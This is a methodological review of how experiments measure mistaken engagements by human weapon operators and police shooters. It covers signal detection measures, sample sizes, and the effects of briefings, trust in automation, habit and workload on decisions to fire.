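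Uncertain features seem to affect performance if one looks only at Bryant and Smith's hit rates, but seem harmless if one looks only at their false engagement rates. Because Bryant and Smith published both, readers can examine whether participants saw less clearly or changed their readiness to fire, and can check the authors' answer.

That check shows that Bryant and Smith misread the sign of c. They use the formula given above but interpret a positive value as readiness to fire. A hit rate of 0.90 and a false engagement rate of 0.20, which are plausible for this study, give a c of −0.22. A person with those rates leans towards firing, because they attack a fifth of friends and spare only a tenth of enemies. Bryant and Smith conclude that participants grew readier to fire when enemies had uncertain features and more cautious when friends did. With the sign corrected, the results suggest that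 participants grew more cautious when enemies had uncertain features and readier to fire when friends did, though the shifts were small and no block differed reliably from the first. The apparent caution with uncertain enemies may not reflect a changed threshold, since just sparing the two disguised enemies would lower the hit rate and raise c.

The paper also reports that sensitivity (d') did not vary, but the statistics it gives for d' are identical to those for the false engagement rate, including the error term. This looks like a copying error, so the claim has little support.

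The finding about false engagements is weak evidence that uncertain features are safe for friendly troops. Only two friends in ten had an altered feature. If the alteration had doubled their risk from 15 to 30 percent, the rate for the whole block would have risen only from 15 to 18 percent. Based on the variability that Bryant and Smith report, two blocks had to differ by about 7 percentage points for the difference to be significant. (The paper reports 30 participants, but its statistics fit 24.) Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden an effect. Separate rates for the altered figures would have been much more informative.

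A newer study of military personnel found a clearer effect. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024) compared decisions about fully clear camouflage patterns with decisions about patterns at 65 percent clarity. With the unclear patterns, participants had lower sensitivity and were more willing to shoot, and the second effect was much larger. Both changes raise the false engagement rate. The effect may have been easier to detect because the uncertainty affected every target in the unclear condition, rather than two in twenty.

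### Weighting errors by their cost

In the original example, A misses four enemies and attacks eight forbidden targets, while B misses one enemy and attacks 24 forbidden targets. B therefore stops three more enemies but makes 16 more false engagements. If harms are simply added up, B is the better operator only if a missed enemy does more than 5.3 times as much damage as a false engagement. With 1,600 forbidden targets and the same error rates, the ratio would have to be above 53.

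The bell-curve model also gives the criterion with the lowest expected cost:

c = ln(R) / d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and R is the number of forbidden targets per enemy multiplied by how many times worse a false engagement is than a miss. If the two errors are equally bad and there are four forbidden targets per enemy, an operator with A's sensitivity should have a c of 0.47, so both A and B fire too readily. With 40 forbidden targets per enemy, the best c is 1.26. An operator who used it would attack only about 5 of the 1,600 forbidden targets, but also only about 23 of the 40 enemies. Few commanders would accept that hit rate, which suggests that the solution in such a setting is better sensitivity.

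Experimenters should choose the weights before they see the results, and publish the four raw counts so that readers can apply their own. They should also report how the task rewarded participants. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) explains that people can adjust their criterion to the payoffs of each outcome. A game that awards ten points for hitting an enemy and deducts one for hitting a civilian therefore encourages participants to shoot. Weights are useful for comparing operators or designs, but in law no number of correct attacks makes up for a breach of the duty to aim only at military targets.

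### Targets, missions and people

In the close-combat trial from *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 7 of the 24 participants (29 percent) shot somebody unarmed. Each participant met two unarmed role players, and 8 of those 48 encounters ended in a shot, so the rate per target was 17 percent. A paper that reports either rate without its denominator can mislead readers.

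Another problem with rates per mission is that they depend on how many forbidden targets a mission contains. If an operator has a 5 percent chance of attacking each one, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one false engagement is 40 percent with ten forbidden targets and 92 percent with 50. Biggs and colleagues counted wrong shots per run of a scene, which may partly explain why extra bystanders raised the odds of a wrong shot so sharply in their study.

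A commander planning a patrol may well want the error rate per mission. For studying judgment, the rate per target is better, with each decision counted once. A single burst that kills four civilians in a car therefore counts as one false engagement, with the four deaths logged separately.

### Repeated decisions by the same person

If 20 participants each see 20 forbidden targets and make 20 false engagements in total, the overall rate is 5 percent whether each participant made one mistake or one participant shot every target they saw. One mistake each would suggest that the task is hard, while 20 by one participant would suggest that this person misunderstood the rules. A statistical test that treats the 400 decisions as independent gives the same result in both cases, and usually overstates the result's precision.

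Pooling everyone's decisions can distort d' as well. Operators A and B together attack 75 of 80 enemies and 32 of 320 forbidden targets, which gives a d' of 2.82, lower than either operator's own d'. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only when people have similar sensitivity and criteria.

Some targets are also easier to misjudge than others. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) describes the same problem in research on lying, where some speakers seem dishonest even when they tell the truth. In a shooting task, one badly lit picture of a farmer might account for most of the errors, and the result would then mainly reflect that picture.

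Their solution is a mixed model, a regression that analyses each decision separately and estimates how much people and scenes differ. In its basic form:

z(probability of attack) = −c + d' × T

T is +½ for a permitted target and −½ for a forbidden one. The analyst lets c and d' vary between participants and adds an adjustment for each scene. When someone has made only a few decisions, the model moves that person's estimate towards the group average, so one lucky or unlucky shot has less influence. The model can also handle missing trials and unequal numbers of targets.

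### Rates of 0 and 1

If a careful participant attacks no forbidden targets, the false engagement rate is 0, its z value is minus infinity, and the formula gives no usable d'. A hit rate of 1 causes the same problem because its z value is plus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that extreme rates are especially likely when false alarms have severe consequences. In these experiments a false alarm can represent shooting a civilian, which a soldier should treat as a severe consequence.

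Researchers deal with this by adjusting the rates slightly, in different ways. For example, a participant might attack 18 of 20 enemies and none of 20 forbidden targets.

- The most common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of targets of that kind. The false engagement rate becomes 0.025 and d' is 3.24.
- The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false engagements, and 1 to each number of targets. It changes both rates and gives a d' of 3.16. Its advocates apply it to every participant, including those without extreme rates.
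- *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* (2019), which used a shooting task, set the lowest possible false engagement rate at 1/(n+1). Here that is 0.048, and d' is 2.95.

The choice of correction changes d' by almost 0.3, about four times the difference between A and B. Researchers should therefore report which correction they used and how many participants' rates needed it. Mixed models usually avoid the problem because they do not calculate a separate d' from each person's raw rates.

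### How many forbidden targets are enough

If an operator attacks none of a small number of forbidden targets, that is only weak evidence of a low error rate. An operator who attacks 5 percent of forbidden targets in the long run has a 36 percent chance of attacking none of the first 20, and one who attacks 10 percent still has a 12 percent chance.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a new display raises the false engagement rate from 5 to 10 percent. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the usual formula for the number of observations needed in each group:

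n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.05 and 0.10. The value 1.96 corresponds to the customary 5 percent significance test, and 0.84 to a power of 80 percent, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives about 430 per group. Smith and Morrow (1991), in *Sample Size requirements for comparison of proportions*, list a slightly higher figure of 435 for 80 percent power, along with 583 for 90 percent and 719 for 95 percent. In this experiment, these figures count only forbidden targets, however many enemies the participants see.

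They also assume independent decisions. If each participant sees m forbidden targets, the experimenter has to multiply the total number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (always the same). With 20 forbidden targets each, 435 independent decisions would require 22 participants per group. If ρ is only 0.05, the group needs 43 participants. Showing each participant 100 forbidden targets instead of 20 reduces that only to 26, so recruiting more people is often a better use of effort than lengthening the session. Testing each person with both displays, in varied order, can also reduce the number of participants needed, because it compares people with themselves.

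Comparing rates of rarer errors requires far more data. Distinguishing an error rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent takes about 2,300 forbidden targets per group, before any allowance for repeated decisions. Many experimenters therefore make the task difficult, so that errors are more frequent. Bryant and Smith acknowledge that a false engagement rate of 15 to 25 percent is much higher than any commander would want, but they needed frequent errors to compare the blocks.

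## Priming operators and changing what they expect to see

In most shooting experiments, participants know nothing about a figure until it appears. A soldier operating a remote gun usually has earlier information or experience to go on, such as a radio report, a trainer's opinion of the software, or a morning in which every figure was a gunman. "Priming" covers all of these, although they affect decisions in different ways.

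### Four kinds of priming

| Kind of priming | Example at the remote gun | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing about the threat | The radio reports that gunmen have entered the building | The criterion: the soldier fires on weaker evidence |
| Message about the machine | A trainer says the tracking software is usually right | Reliance on the machine |
| Setting full of enemies | Nine of the last ten figures had rifles | The criterion |
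| Habit of firing | The soldier has pulled the trigger 40 times in ten minutes | The action itself: the finger moves before the soldier has finished judging |

A threat briefing can be expected to change sensitivity only if it tells the soldier what to look for. For example, "The gunmen wear red armbands" would improve sensitivity if true. A message about the machine can raise or lower sensitivity. An operator who relies more on the software's labels becomes more accurate if the labels are better than the operator's own judgment and less accurate if they are worse.

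A habit of firing is harder to recognise in the data. If soldiers sometimes fire before they have taken in what they see, they will shoot more friendly troops without hitting many more enemies. The calculated criterion and sensitivity then both fall, even if the soldiers' eyesight and willingness to fire haven't changed.

### Briefings about the threat

Police research shows how a false briefing can lead to a mistaken shooting. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Taylor, 2019) describes a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. The officers heard a radio call about a possible trespasser, then faced a filmed scene in which a man matching the description quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. According to *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a University of Colorado Denver press release, 28 percent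 of officers shot him after the basic call alone. The figure was 62 percent when an update had said that he "appeared to be holding a gun", and 6 percent when it had said that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

The false update raised the rate by 34 percentage points, and the correct one lowered it by 22. If the updates changed only the officers' readiness to fire, they shifted the criterion by almost equal amounts, 0.89 and 0.97. But all three rates are for a man with a phone, so we can't tell from them whether the officers became more ready to fire or worse at telling a phone from a gun.

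Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, gave participants 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" when a picture of a man with a handgun or a harmless object appeared. Before half of the pictures, a message described the man as armed, which was true 75 percent of the time. One of the studies analysed the decisions of 100 police officers, some of whom received these messages. Those officers shot 21.7 percent of the unarmed men whom the message wrongly described as armed, compared with 13.3 percent when the message did not mention a weapon. They failed to shoot 14.5 percent of the armed men when the message correctly described them as armed, compared with 25.0 percent when it did not mention a weapon.

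These rates give a d' of 1.79 without the weapon message and 1.84 with it, while c falls from 0.22 to −0.14. So the message made officers more willing to fire but hardly affected how well they told guns from other objects.

The officers shifted their criterion by less than the messages justified, so the extra wrong shots don't show that they trusted the messages too much. The ratio of unarmed to armed men was one to three after a weapon message and three to one without one, a ninefold difference. By the formula for the optimal criterion, that difference justifies a shift of ln(9)/d', or about 1.2, however the two kinds of error are weighted. The officers shifted by only 0.36. They knew only that the messages were "generally (but not always)" correct, so some caution was reasonable. Taylor attributes the wrong shots in the dispatch experiment to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for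 evidence that supports a first impression. That may be right, but an officer who gave the report only the weight it deserved would also shoot more people after a false one.

Johnson and colleagues also used response times to examine how the messages worked. In their model, a person collects evidence until there is enough to choose. A briefing could move the starting point closer to "shoot", or it could make each piece of evidence look more threatening. They found that the messages made the evidence look more threatening. The starting point moved slightly towards not shooting, which they had not expected. This matters for training because extra viewing time may help less than one would hope. The starting point has less influence the longer a person looks, but the biased reading of the evidence continues for as long as they are looking.

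Advance information can also prevent errors. When students in the same research received no messages, they shot 23.1 percent of unarmed Black men and 18.3 percent of unarmed White men. The racial bias disappeared when a message correctly told them the man's race beforehand, even if it said nothing about weapons.

I expect these effects to run in the same direction for weapon operators, who also have to combine a report with an unclear picture. Expectation is also part of the usual explanation for why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The size of the effects will probably differ. An officer facing a man who reaches into his pocket fears being shot and has a fraction of a second to act, while a soldier at a remote gun is often safer and may have time to zoom in. But the soldier's software may have turned the gun towards the figure because of the same radio report, and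 the soldier could then mistake the report and the software for two independent signs of danger.

A false briefing also complicates the answer key. Suppose an officer hears over the radio that a man has a gun, and the man then quickly pulls out a dark object. Under a key based on the rules, the shot might be excused because of what the officer had been told, but under a key based on identity it would count as an error. The log therefore needs to include every message the operator received, so that analysts can separate errors that began with the operator from those that began with the sender.

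### When nobody knows who the person is

Briefings often don't say who someone is. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked members of the public whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse containing an ISIS chemical-weapons maker and one other person. In the first study, with 464 Americans, 24.2 percent said yes if the other person was an innocent civilian, 77.9 percent if he was an ISIS soldier, and 58.5 percent if nothing was known about him.

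In a follow-up with 93 people, 61 percent thought the unidentified person belonged to ISIS. Those who favoured bombing put the probability at 71 percent on average, compared with 46 percent among those who opposed it. People may have favoured bombing because they assumed he was an enemy, or they may have made that assumption afterwards to justify their choice. Participants gave nearly the same probability, about 56 percent, when the story involved two invented countries, so the assumption did not depend on hostility to ISIS.

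Most participants who accepted the unidentified man's death were not choosing him as a target. In another of the studies, participants rated how appropriate it would be to fire at each person if he were alone, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ISIS leader in that version of the story averaged 6.0 and the bystander 1.9. The experiments therefore mainly measure how much incidental harm people will accept, rather than mistaken engagement. They also don't measure sensitivity, because participants read a story rather than examining a picture.

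When people aren't told what something is, they assume an identity for it. This matters for weapon operators because a display that marks a vehicle "unknown" may lead one soldier to think "probably hostile" and another to think "not yet cleared to fire". Experimenters can measure this by asking participants, after the session, what share of the unknown targets they had assumed were enemies.

### Telling operators how far to trust the machine

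Clare's MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), describes an experiment that primed operators' trust in scheduling software. Forty-eight students and researchers each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, while the software assigned the vehicles' tasks. After training, one group read six favourable quotations about the software from earlier users, another read six complaints, and a control group read nothing. Each participant then completed two 20-minute missions, searching for ten hidden tanks and boats, identifying them, and approving attacks on hostile ones when the rules of engagement allowed.

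The software's plans were good but not the best possible, so Clare expected sceptical operators to step in more often and do better. A computer model predicted that the group primed with complaints would search 12 percent more of the area than the group primed with praise.

According to The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), people who had read quotations praising the software gave it higher trust ratings, and people who had read complaints gave it lower ones. But the groups did not differ significantly in performance. A difference appeared only among people who often played computer games, who tended to trust the software too much at first. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) report in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that gamers primed to trust the software less achieved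 10 percent better system performance than gamers primed to trust it more.

The gamer finding is suggestive, but it comes from a subset of 48 people, and Clare's advance predictions about priming were about operators in general. The benefit of distrust also depends on how good the software is. If the scheduler had been better than any human planner, the same complaints would probably have made performance worse.

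The experiment primed operators of an armed unmanned vehicle and counted their mistaken kills. Clare lists the "number of mistaken targets destroyed" as one of five performance measures, alongside area searched, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets correctly destroyed. The main finding, however, concerns trust and overall performance, and the abstract of the 2015 article does not mention mistaken kills.

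The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect on false engagements. Each mission contained five friendly targets, so a group of 16 people could encounter at most 160 over two missions, far fewer than the roughly 435 per group needed to detect a rise in the false engagement rate from 5 to 10 percent. The count of false engagements also seems to omit hostile targets that operators destroyed when the rules forbade it, which a scoring key based on the rules would count as errors.

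There is little reason to expect a large effect in any case, because the participants learned to trust or distrust a scheduler. The software decided which vehicle went where, while the operator identified targets using sensor views and messages from a command centre. An operator who distrusts the scheduler has no particular reason to doubt that a tank is hostile. An experiment on mistaken engagements should prime trust in software that labels targets. Clare describes earlier studies that came closer to this, in which participants were told either that a detection aid usually made about half as many errors as most people, or that it usually made about ten errors in 200 trials. The wording subtly changed how much they relied on the aid.

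### Settings full of enemies and the habit of firing

*Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people shoot more friends when most of the people they meet are enemies. In the first experiment, students with infrared guns cleared nine areas on one floor of a building. A research assistant waited in each area, wearing a hat to play an enemy and no hat to play a friend. Each student made four circuits at each of three proportions of enemies. The students shot every enemy. They also shot 3.6 percent of friends when 11 percent of the people were enemies, 4.8 percent when half were, and 23.5 percent when 89 percent were.

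The analysis covered only seven students. In the enemy-heavy condition each met four friends, so one wrong shot raised a student's error rate by 25 percentage points. The percentages imply that the whole group made about eight, six and seven wrong shots in the three conditions, even though the number of friends fell from about 224 to 28. The error rate per friend is still the right measure of judgment, but seven wrong shots are too few to estimate it reliably.

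The second experiment is stronger, although it had only 13 participants. Each student stood in a corridor and watched a doorway, where a masked assistant appeared for about a second and a half every four seconds. A cap worn forwards meant a friend and a cap worn backwards meant an enemy. With 180 appearances per condition, students shot 1.2 percent of friends when enemies were rare and 32.7 percent (about 85 wrong shots) when enemies made up 89 percent of the targets. *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013) appears to describe the same 13 people, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

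Wilson and colleagues think that repeated firing prepares the movement so thoroughly that people can't stop it in time when a friend appears. As evidence, they note that students who fired faster also shot more friends (a correlation of −0.64 between response time and errors). They reject an older explanation, that people's minds wander during such a repetitive task.

The rival explanation is that the students sensibly changed their criterion. If eight out of nine people are enemies, firing on weaker evidence reduces the total number of errors. Wilson and colleagues do not calculate d' or c, but their averages give rough estimates. When enemies were rare, d' was about 4.5 and c was 0. When enemies were common, d' fell to about 3.0 and c to about −1.0. A student who kept a d' of 4.5 and considered both errors equally bad should have shot only about 4 percent of friends when enemies were common.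 The students shot 33 percent, so a change of criterion alone doesn't explain the result.

But the students may also have chosen to hurry. They fired about 137 milliseconds sooner when enemies were common, and a quicker look could explain the lower sensitivity. With a d' of 3.0, a student using the best criterion would shoot about 22 percent of friends. This would rise to 33 percent if the student thought sparing an enemy was two to three times as bad as shooting a friend. This weighting is plausible because the instructions asked for speed, and the students knew that everyone who appeared would aim a gun at them. These calculations are approximate because the students missed very few enemies, but they show that both explanations remain possible.

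The difference affects what counts as a mistaken engagement. A soldier who misreads the cap believes the friend is an enemy, but one who reads it correctly and can't stop the trigger finger has no false belief, so that shot is closer to an aiming error. Better cameras might help with misreading but would do little for a movement the soldier can't stop.

Experimenters could tell them apart in several ways.

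- Ask participants straight after each shot whom they hit. People who failed to stop should often know at once that it was a friend.
- Lock the trigger for the first second after a target appears. This should remove most failures to stop, while a changed criterion would still produce errors.
- Make participants press one button to fire and another to hold fire, as Johnson and colleagues did, so that holding fire is also a practised movement.
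- After a long run of enemies, announce truthfully that half of the next targets will be friends. Expectations should change immediately, but a habit should take longer to fade.

Ordinary shooting tasks change participants' expectations and their habit of shooting at the same time. For example, the many shoot scenes that Biggs and colleagues used to build a habit also taught participants to expect enemies. Some errors in such tasks may come from the test's repetitive pattern.

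For semi-autonomous weapons, the effect of habit should depend on the controls. A remote gunner with a trigger is in much the same position as Wilson's students. An operator who has to read a message and click "approve" has more time to stop, although clicking the same button hundreds of times could become a habit too. If the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it, the usual response is to do nothing, so the error from habit would be to let an attack on a friend go ahead.

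### Choosing a neutral control group

A study that compares only "the building is full of gunmen" with "the building is full of families" can show that briefings affect errors, but not whether the first briefing increased them or the second reduced them. Taylor avoided this problem by including officers who heard only the basic call, without an update. The officers who heard an update also heard one more message, but that alone can't explain why one update raised the error rate and the other lowered it.

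In the experiments by Johnson and colleagues, a message that did not mention a weapon meant that the man was probably unarmed, and participants could learn this. Students shot 29.2 percent of unarmed men after a false weapon message, 18.5 percent after a message that left out weapons, and 20.7 percent in a separate block with no messages. The separate block is the better control because it did not give participants this cue. Compared with that block, the false message added 8.5 percentage points; compared with messages that left out weapons, it added 10.7.

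The control group should also spend as much time reading or listening as the other groups. Clare's control group read nothing, so its members missed both the opinions of the software and the extra reading before the mission. Giving them six quotations about the comfort of the chair would have made a better comparison. For threat briefings, a neutral message might give the building's location and the colour of its door.

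When experimenters prime participants through the mix of targets, every mix creates some expectation. Participants who see equal numbers of friends and enemies learn to expect an enemy half the time. It is better to test several mixes, including one close to what operators meet in the field, and to report the error rate for each.

### Testing whether a warning reduces errors

If false expectations cause mistaken engagements, an obvious remedy is to warn operators that reports and labels may be wrong. Greitzer and Andrews (2009) argue in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* that training should counter false expectations, but they propose a research agenda and don't test the idea. Participants in an Australian experiment on AI advice were warned that the labels might be wrong. To evaluate such a warning, an experimenter has to count attacks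 on enemies as well as on forbidden targets. The following figures are invented.

| Instruction | Enemies attacked | Forbidden targets attacked | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| "Reports may be wrong" | 78% | 10% | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| "Reports may be wrong, so check the hands first" | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

Both warnings halve the false engagement rate. The general warning does so by making operators reluctant to fire, so they also fail to engage 12 more enemies in every hundred, while the specific warning improves their judgment. A commander might accept either, but a study that reported only the false engagement rate would make them look equally good.

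The experiment also needs both accurate and inaccurate briefings, with half of the participants in each case receiving the warning. A warning that reduces errors after false reports may also lead operators to ignore true ones. An operator who ignores a correct radio report that a friendly patrol has entered the building could get the patrol killed.

Someone who has just shot a man holding a phone because the radio reported a gun will probably trust the next report less, with or without a warning. The first false report should therefore be analyzed separately, even though this leaves only one decision per person. Detecting a drop in mistaken shootings from Taylor's 62 percent to 45 percent would take about 130 people per group, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Some participants should get their first false report early and others only after a long series of correct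 ones, because operators may stop thinking about the warning over time.

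## Raising workload and time pressure

Suppose the soldier operating the remote gun now has to watch four windows, answer a radio and steer a small drone. The extra work could lead to a mistaken attack in several ways.

- The soldier checks less, and fires at a long thin object without zooming in to see whether it is a rifle.
- The soldier loses track of friendly forces, because the radio announced a patrol in the building while the drone was heading for a wall.
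- The soldier fires earlier, to get back to the other tasks.
- The soldier relies more on the software and accepts its label without looking at the figure.

Extra work can also prevent mistaken engagements, because a soldier who is too busy to look at a window won't shoot anyone in it, whether enemy or civilian. A study that reports only overall accuracy may therefore show worse performance even though the operators shot fewer civilians.

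### Setting and measuring workload

Researchers usually raise workload by giving the operator more vehicles, a second task or a shorter deadline. Mental arithmetic is a common second task because listening to recorded sums leaves the shooter's eyes and hands free.

To check that the change worked, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also compare the six factors in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. A factor that someone chooses in five of the 15 pairs gets a third of the weight in that person's overall score. People fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so it can't show how busy they were at the moment they fired.

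Performance on the second task is another measure. If shooters get more sums wrong while shooting than while sitting still, shooting is taking attention away from the sums. Scribner and Harper (2001), in *The Effects of Mental Workload*, found significant differences of this kind among 16 US Marines doing arithmetic and memory tasks. Shooters can keep their shooting steady by neglecting the sums, so a study should report both shooting and second-task scores.

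Eye trackers record blinks, where people look and for how long, and pupil size. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tracked the eyes of 30 people who supervised a convoy of three vehicles while looking for armed civilians. Average workload ratings fell from 69 to 55 when software took over the vehicles' spacing, and to 47 when it also planned the route. Pupils were widest without the software. But the people with the widest pupils did not give the highest workload ratings, so pupil size seems better suited to comparing conditions than to identifying an overloaded operator.

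Participants clicked on armed civilians to mark them and did not fire. They wrongly marked an average of 2.4 people or vehicles per mission without the software, 3.2 with partial help and 2.4 with full help, but the overall difference was not significant. Rated workload fell substantially without a clear drop in false identifications.

### Shots at friendly targets

Two US Army experiments counted shots at friendly targets while varying workload. *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Target Characteristics on Soldier Shooting Performance* (Scribner, 2002) describes a test in which 12 infantry soldiers faced 24 pop-up silhouettes, half of them friendly. A white or grey circle on the chest marked a friend, and each target stayed up for two, three or four seconds. *Effects of Cognitive Workload on Decision Accuracy, Shooting Performance, and Cortical Activity* (Kerick and Allender, 2004) reports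 that the soldiers shot at friendly targets at a significantly higher rate when they also had to solve sums.

Kerick and Allender's own experiment did not find this effect. They tested 17 Marines and an Army Ranger in a simulator and varied the arithmetic and the deadline separately. Targets stayed up for either two to four seconds or four to six seconds. The friendly-fire error rate was 2.93 percent with the short exposure and 0.62 percent with the long one. If these are percentages of the friendly targets, they represent about 19 and 4 wrong shots.

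The arithmetic had no significant effect on these errors, although it raised workload ratings from about 20 to 47. Shortening the exposure raised the ratings by much less, from 27 to 39. The ratings therefore understated the danger of the shorter exposure relative to the arithmetic. Brain recordings suggested that the shooters kept up their performance during the arithmetic by either changing strategy or working harder.

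The second task may still have had an effect. If the comparison was as precise as the one for exposure time, a difference of less than about 1.9 percentage points would not have been significant. Errors averaged under 2 percent, so the arithmetic could have doubled them without producing a significant difference. Scribner's targets may also have been harder to tell apart, since friends differed from enemies by a mark on the chest, whereas Kerick and Allender's targets differed in colour.

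With less time, shooters fired about half a second sooner and hit 36 percent of targets instead of 59 percent. They also fired more wrong shots. This pattern looks more like a loss of sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) than a greater readiness to fire, but hurried aiming must explain part of the fall in hits.

*Friend/foe Identification Accuracy And Shooting Performance* (Burke, 2007) also found that time strongly affected how many enemies participants hit, while a second task had no detectable effect. Officer cadets saw three pop-up figures for one, three, five or seven seconds while also checking a drone picture for possible targets. In half of the trials, one of the figures was an enemy. Playing a demanding video game for half an hour beforehand had no detectable effect either. However, the statistics imply that only ten cadets took part, and the accuracy score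 counted enemies hit, not friends shot.

In Burke's earlier experiment, students protected the main task of shooting. Their shooting did not get significantly worse when they had to remember unit numbers and locations, but they made more memory errors when an enemy was on the screen. They also rated the work as harder when they had more to remember. Simon, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Load Impairs Time to Initiate and Complete Shooting Tasks*, found that officer cadets shot more slowly under cognitive load. This delay isn't evidence of more wrong shots, because it could be harmless or even useful if the shooter spends it looking.

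The evidence that short deadlines cause mistaken engagements is therefore stronger than the evidence that a second task does. The evidence on deadlines is still thin, because the clearest result comes from only 18 shooters and about two dozen wrong shots.

### One person as gunner and robot operator

The US Army once planned a tank with a crew of three and no dedicated operator for the platoon's ground robot. A computer model of the crew's workload suggested that the gunner had the most spare capacity, but in some runs the simulated gunner stopped looking for targets to control the robot. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested 24 university students on the combined job of gunner and robot operator.

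Each student rode through a simulated landscape for about 15 minutes at a time, with ten enemies and ten civilians along the route. They used a joystick to turn the sensors, zoom in and fire. They were told to attack the enemies and report the civilians aloud. They also looked for targets through the robot's cameras and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds, such as a puzzle about directions or a check on radio call signs.

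Every student did three versions of the robot task, in varied order. In the easiest, the robot drove itself and the student watched its video. In the second, the robot again drove itself, but the student also had to examine still pictures and label targets on a map. In the third, the student drove the robot by joystick and labelled the targets.

Software helped with the gunnery by showing the direction of enemies with a dot on the screen and a vibrating belt. Half of the students had an aid prone to false alarms, which signalled all ten enemies but also gave eight alerts when there was no target. The others had an aid prone to misses, which signalled only two of the ten enemies but never gave a false alert. Each aid was right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60 percent, and neither signalled civilians.

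| Robot task | Workload rating | Enemies found, false-alarm-prone aid | Enemies found, miss-prone aid | Civilians reported, false-alarm-prone aid | Civilians reported, miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the video | 61 | 78% | 61% | 33% | 58% |
| Check still pictures | 70 | 55% | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| Drive by joystick | 78 | 64% | 50% | 32% | 41% |

Students found significantly more enemies when they only had to watch the robot's video. But with the false-alarm-prone aid, they found more enemies while driving the robot than while checking pictures, even though they rated driving as harder.

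The better aid depended on the students' attention skill, which Chen and Terrence measured with a 21-item questionnaire about how well people focus and switch between tasks. Students who rated themselves low found more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid, while those who rated themselves high did better with the miss-prone aid. Chen and Terrence think the first group followed the alerts because they struggled to do several things at once, while the second trusted their own searching and ignored an aid that gave so many false alarms. The two groups reported similar trust in the aid, even though they behaved differently.

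Among students with the miss-prone aid, those with low attention scores seemed to rely on it more as the robot task got harder, but only 12 students had that aid and the trend was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if workload makes people rely more on automation. The attention scores came from a questionnaire, which measures what people believe about their attention rather than how well they switch it between tasks.

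Students with high attention scores also reported more civilians when using the miss-prone aid, apparently because they had to keep searching the scene. The paper reports this interaction as significant at the 5 percent level, but its statistic, F(1,16) = 3.602, corresponds to a p value of about 0.08. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, people noticed fewer civilians when a perfectly reliable aid pointed out the enemies. An aid that improves an operator's hit rate may therefore make the operator less aware of other people in the scene.

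The listed measures are enemies found, civilians reported, performance on the robot and communication tasks, and workload, but not shots at civilians. A student who failed to report a civilian may not have seen that person, or may have forgotten to speak. The experiment therefore shows poorer detection under higher workload, but not more mistaken engagements. To measure mistaken engagements, the experimenters would have had to log every shot at a civilian and make some of the false alerts point at civilians.

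### Supervising several missiles or drones

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, which an operator can redirect in flight. The participants sent missiles to urgent new targets while handling other requests. Their performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly at 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain also proposed that performance starts to decline once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

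The limit of sixteen missiles depends on how often each missile needs attention, so it does not apply generally. The operators chose which missile to send to a target but did not judge whether the target was hostile. The result is evidence that operators control missiles less well under a high workload, but it does not show whether busier operators would attack more friendly or protected targets.

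Losing awareness of what each vehicle is doing can reduce the number of vehicles a person can manage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. One operator can manage ten. If the operator first needs a minute to work out what the drone has been doing, one operator can manage only five. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including such delays cut the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 percent, mainly because of lost awareness. Even when the software acted unless the operator intervened, the cut was 36 percent. For an armed drone, that first minute matters because the operator may have forgotten which nearby vehicles are friendly.

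*The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) used a task closer to a decision to fire. Each of 101 students supervised four simulated drones for an hour. One of their tasks was to tell hostile tanks from allied ones in a blurred picture and decide within 20 seconds whether to authorise a weapon release. Software recommended an answer, which was right 80 percent of the time. Some students had about six tasks a minute and others had 14.

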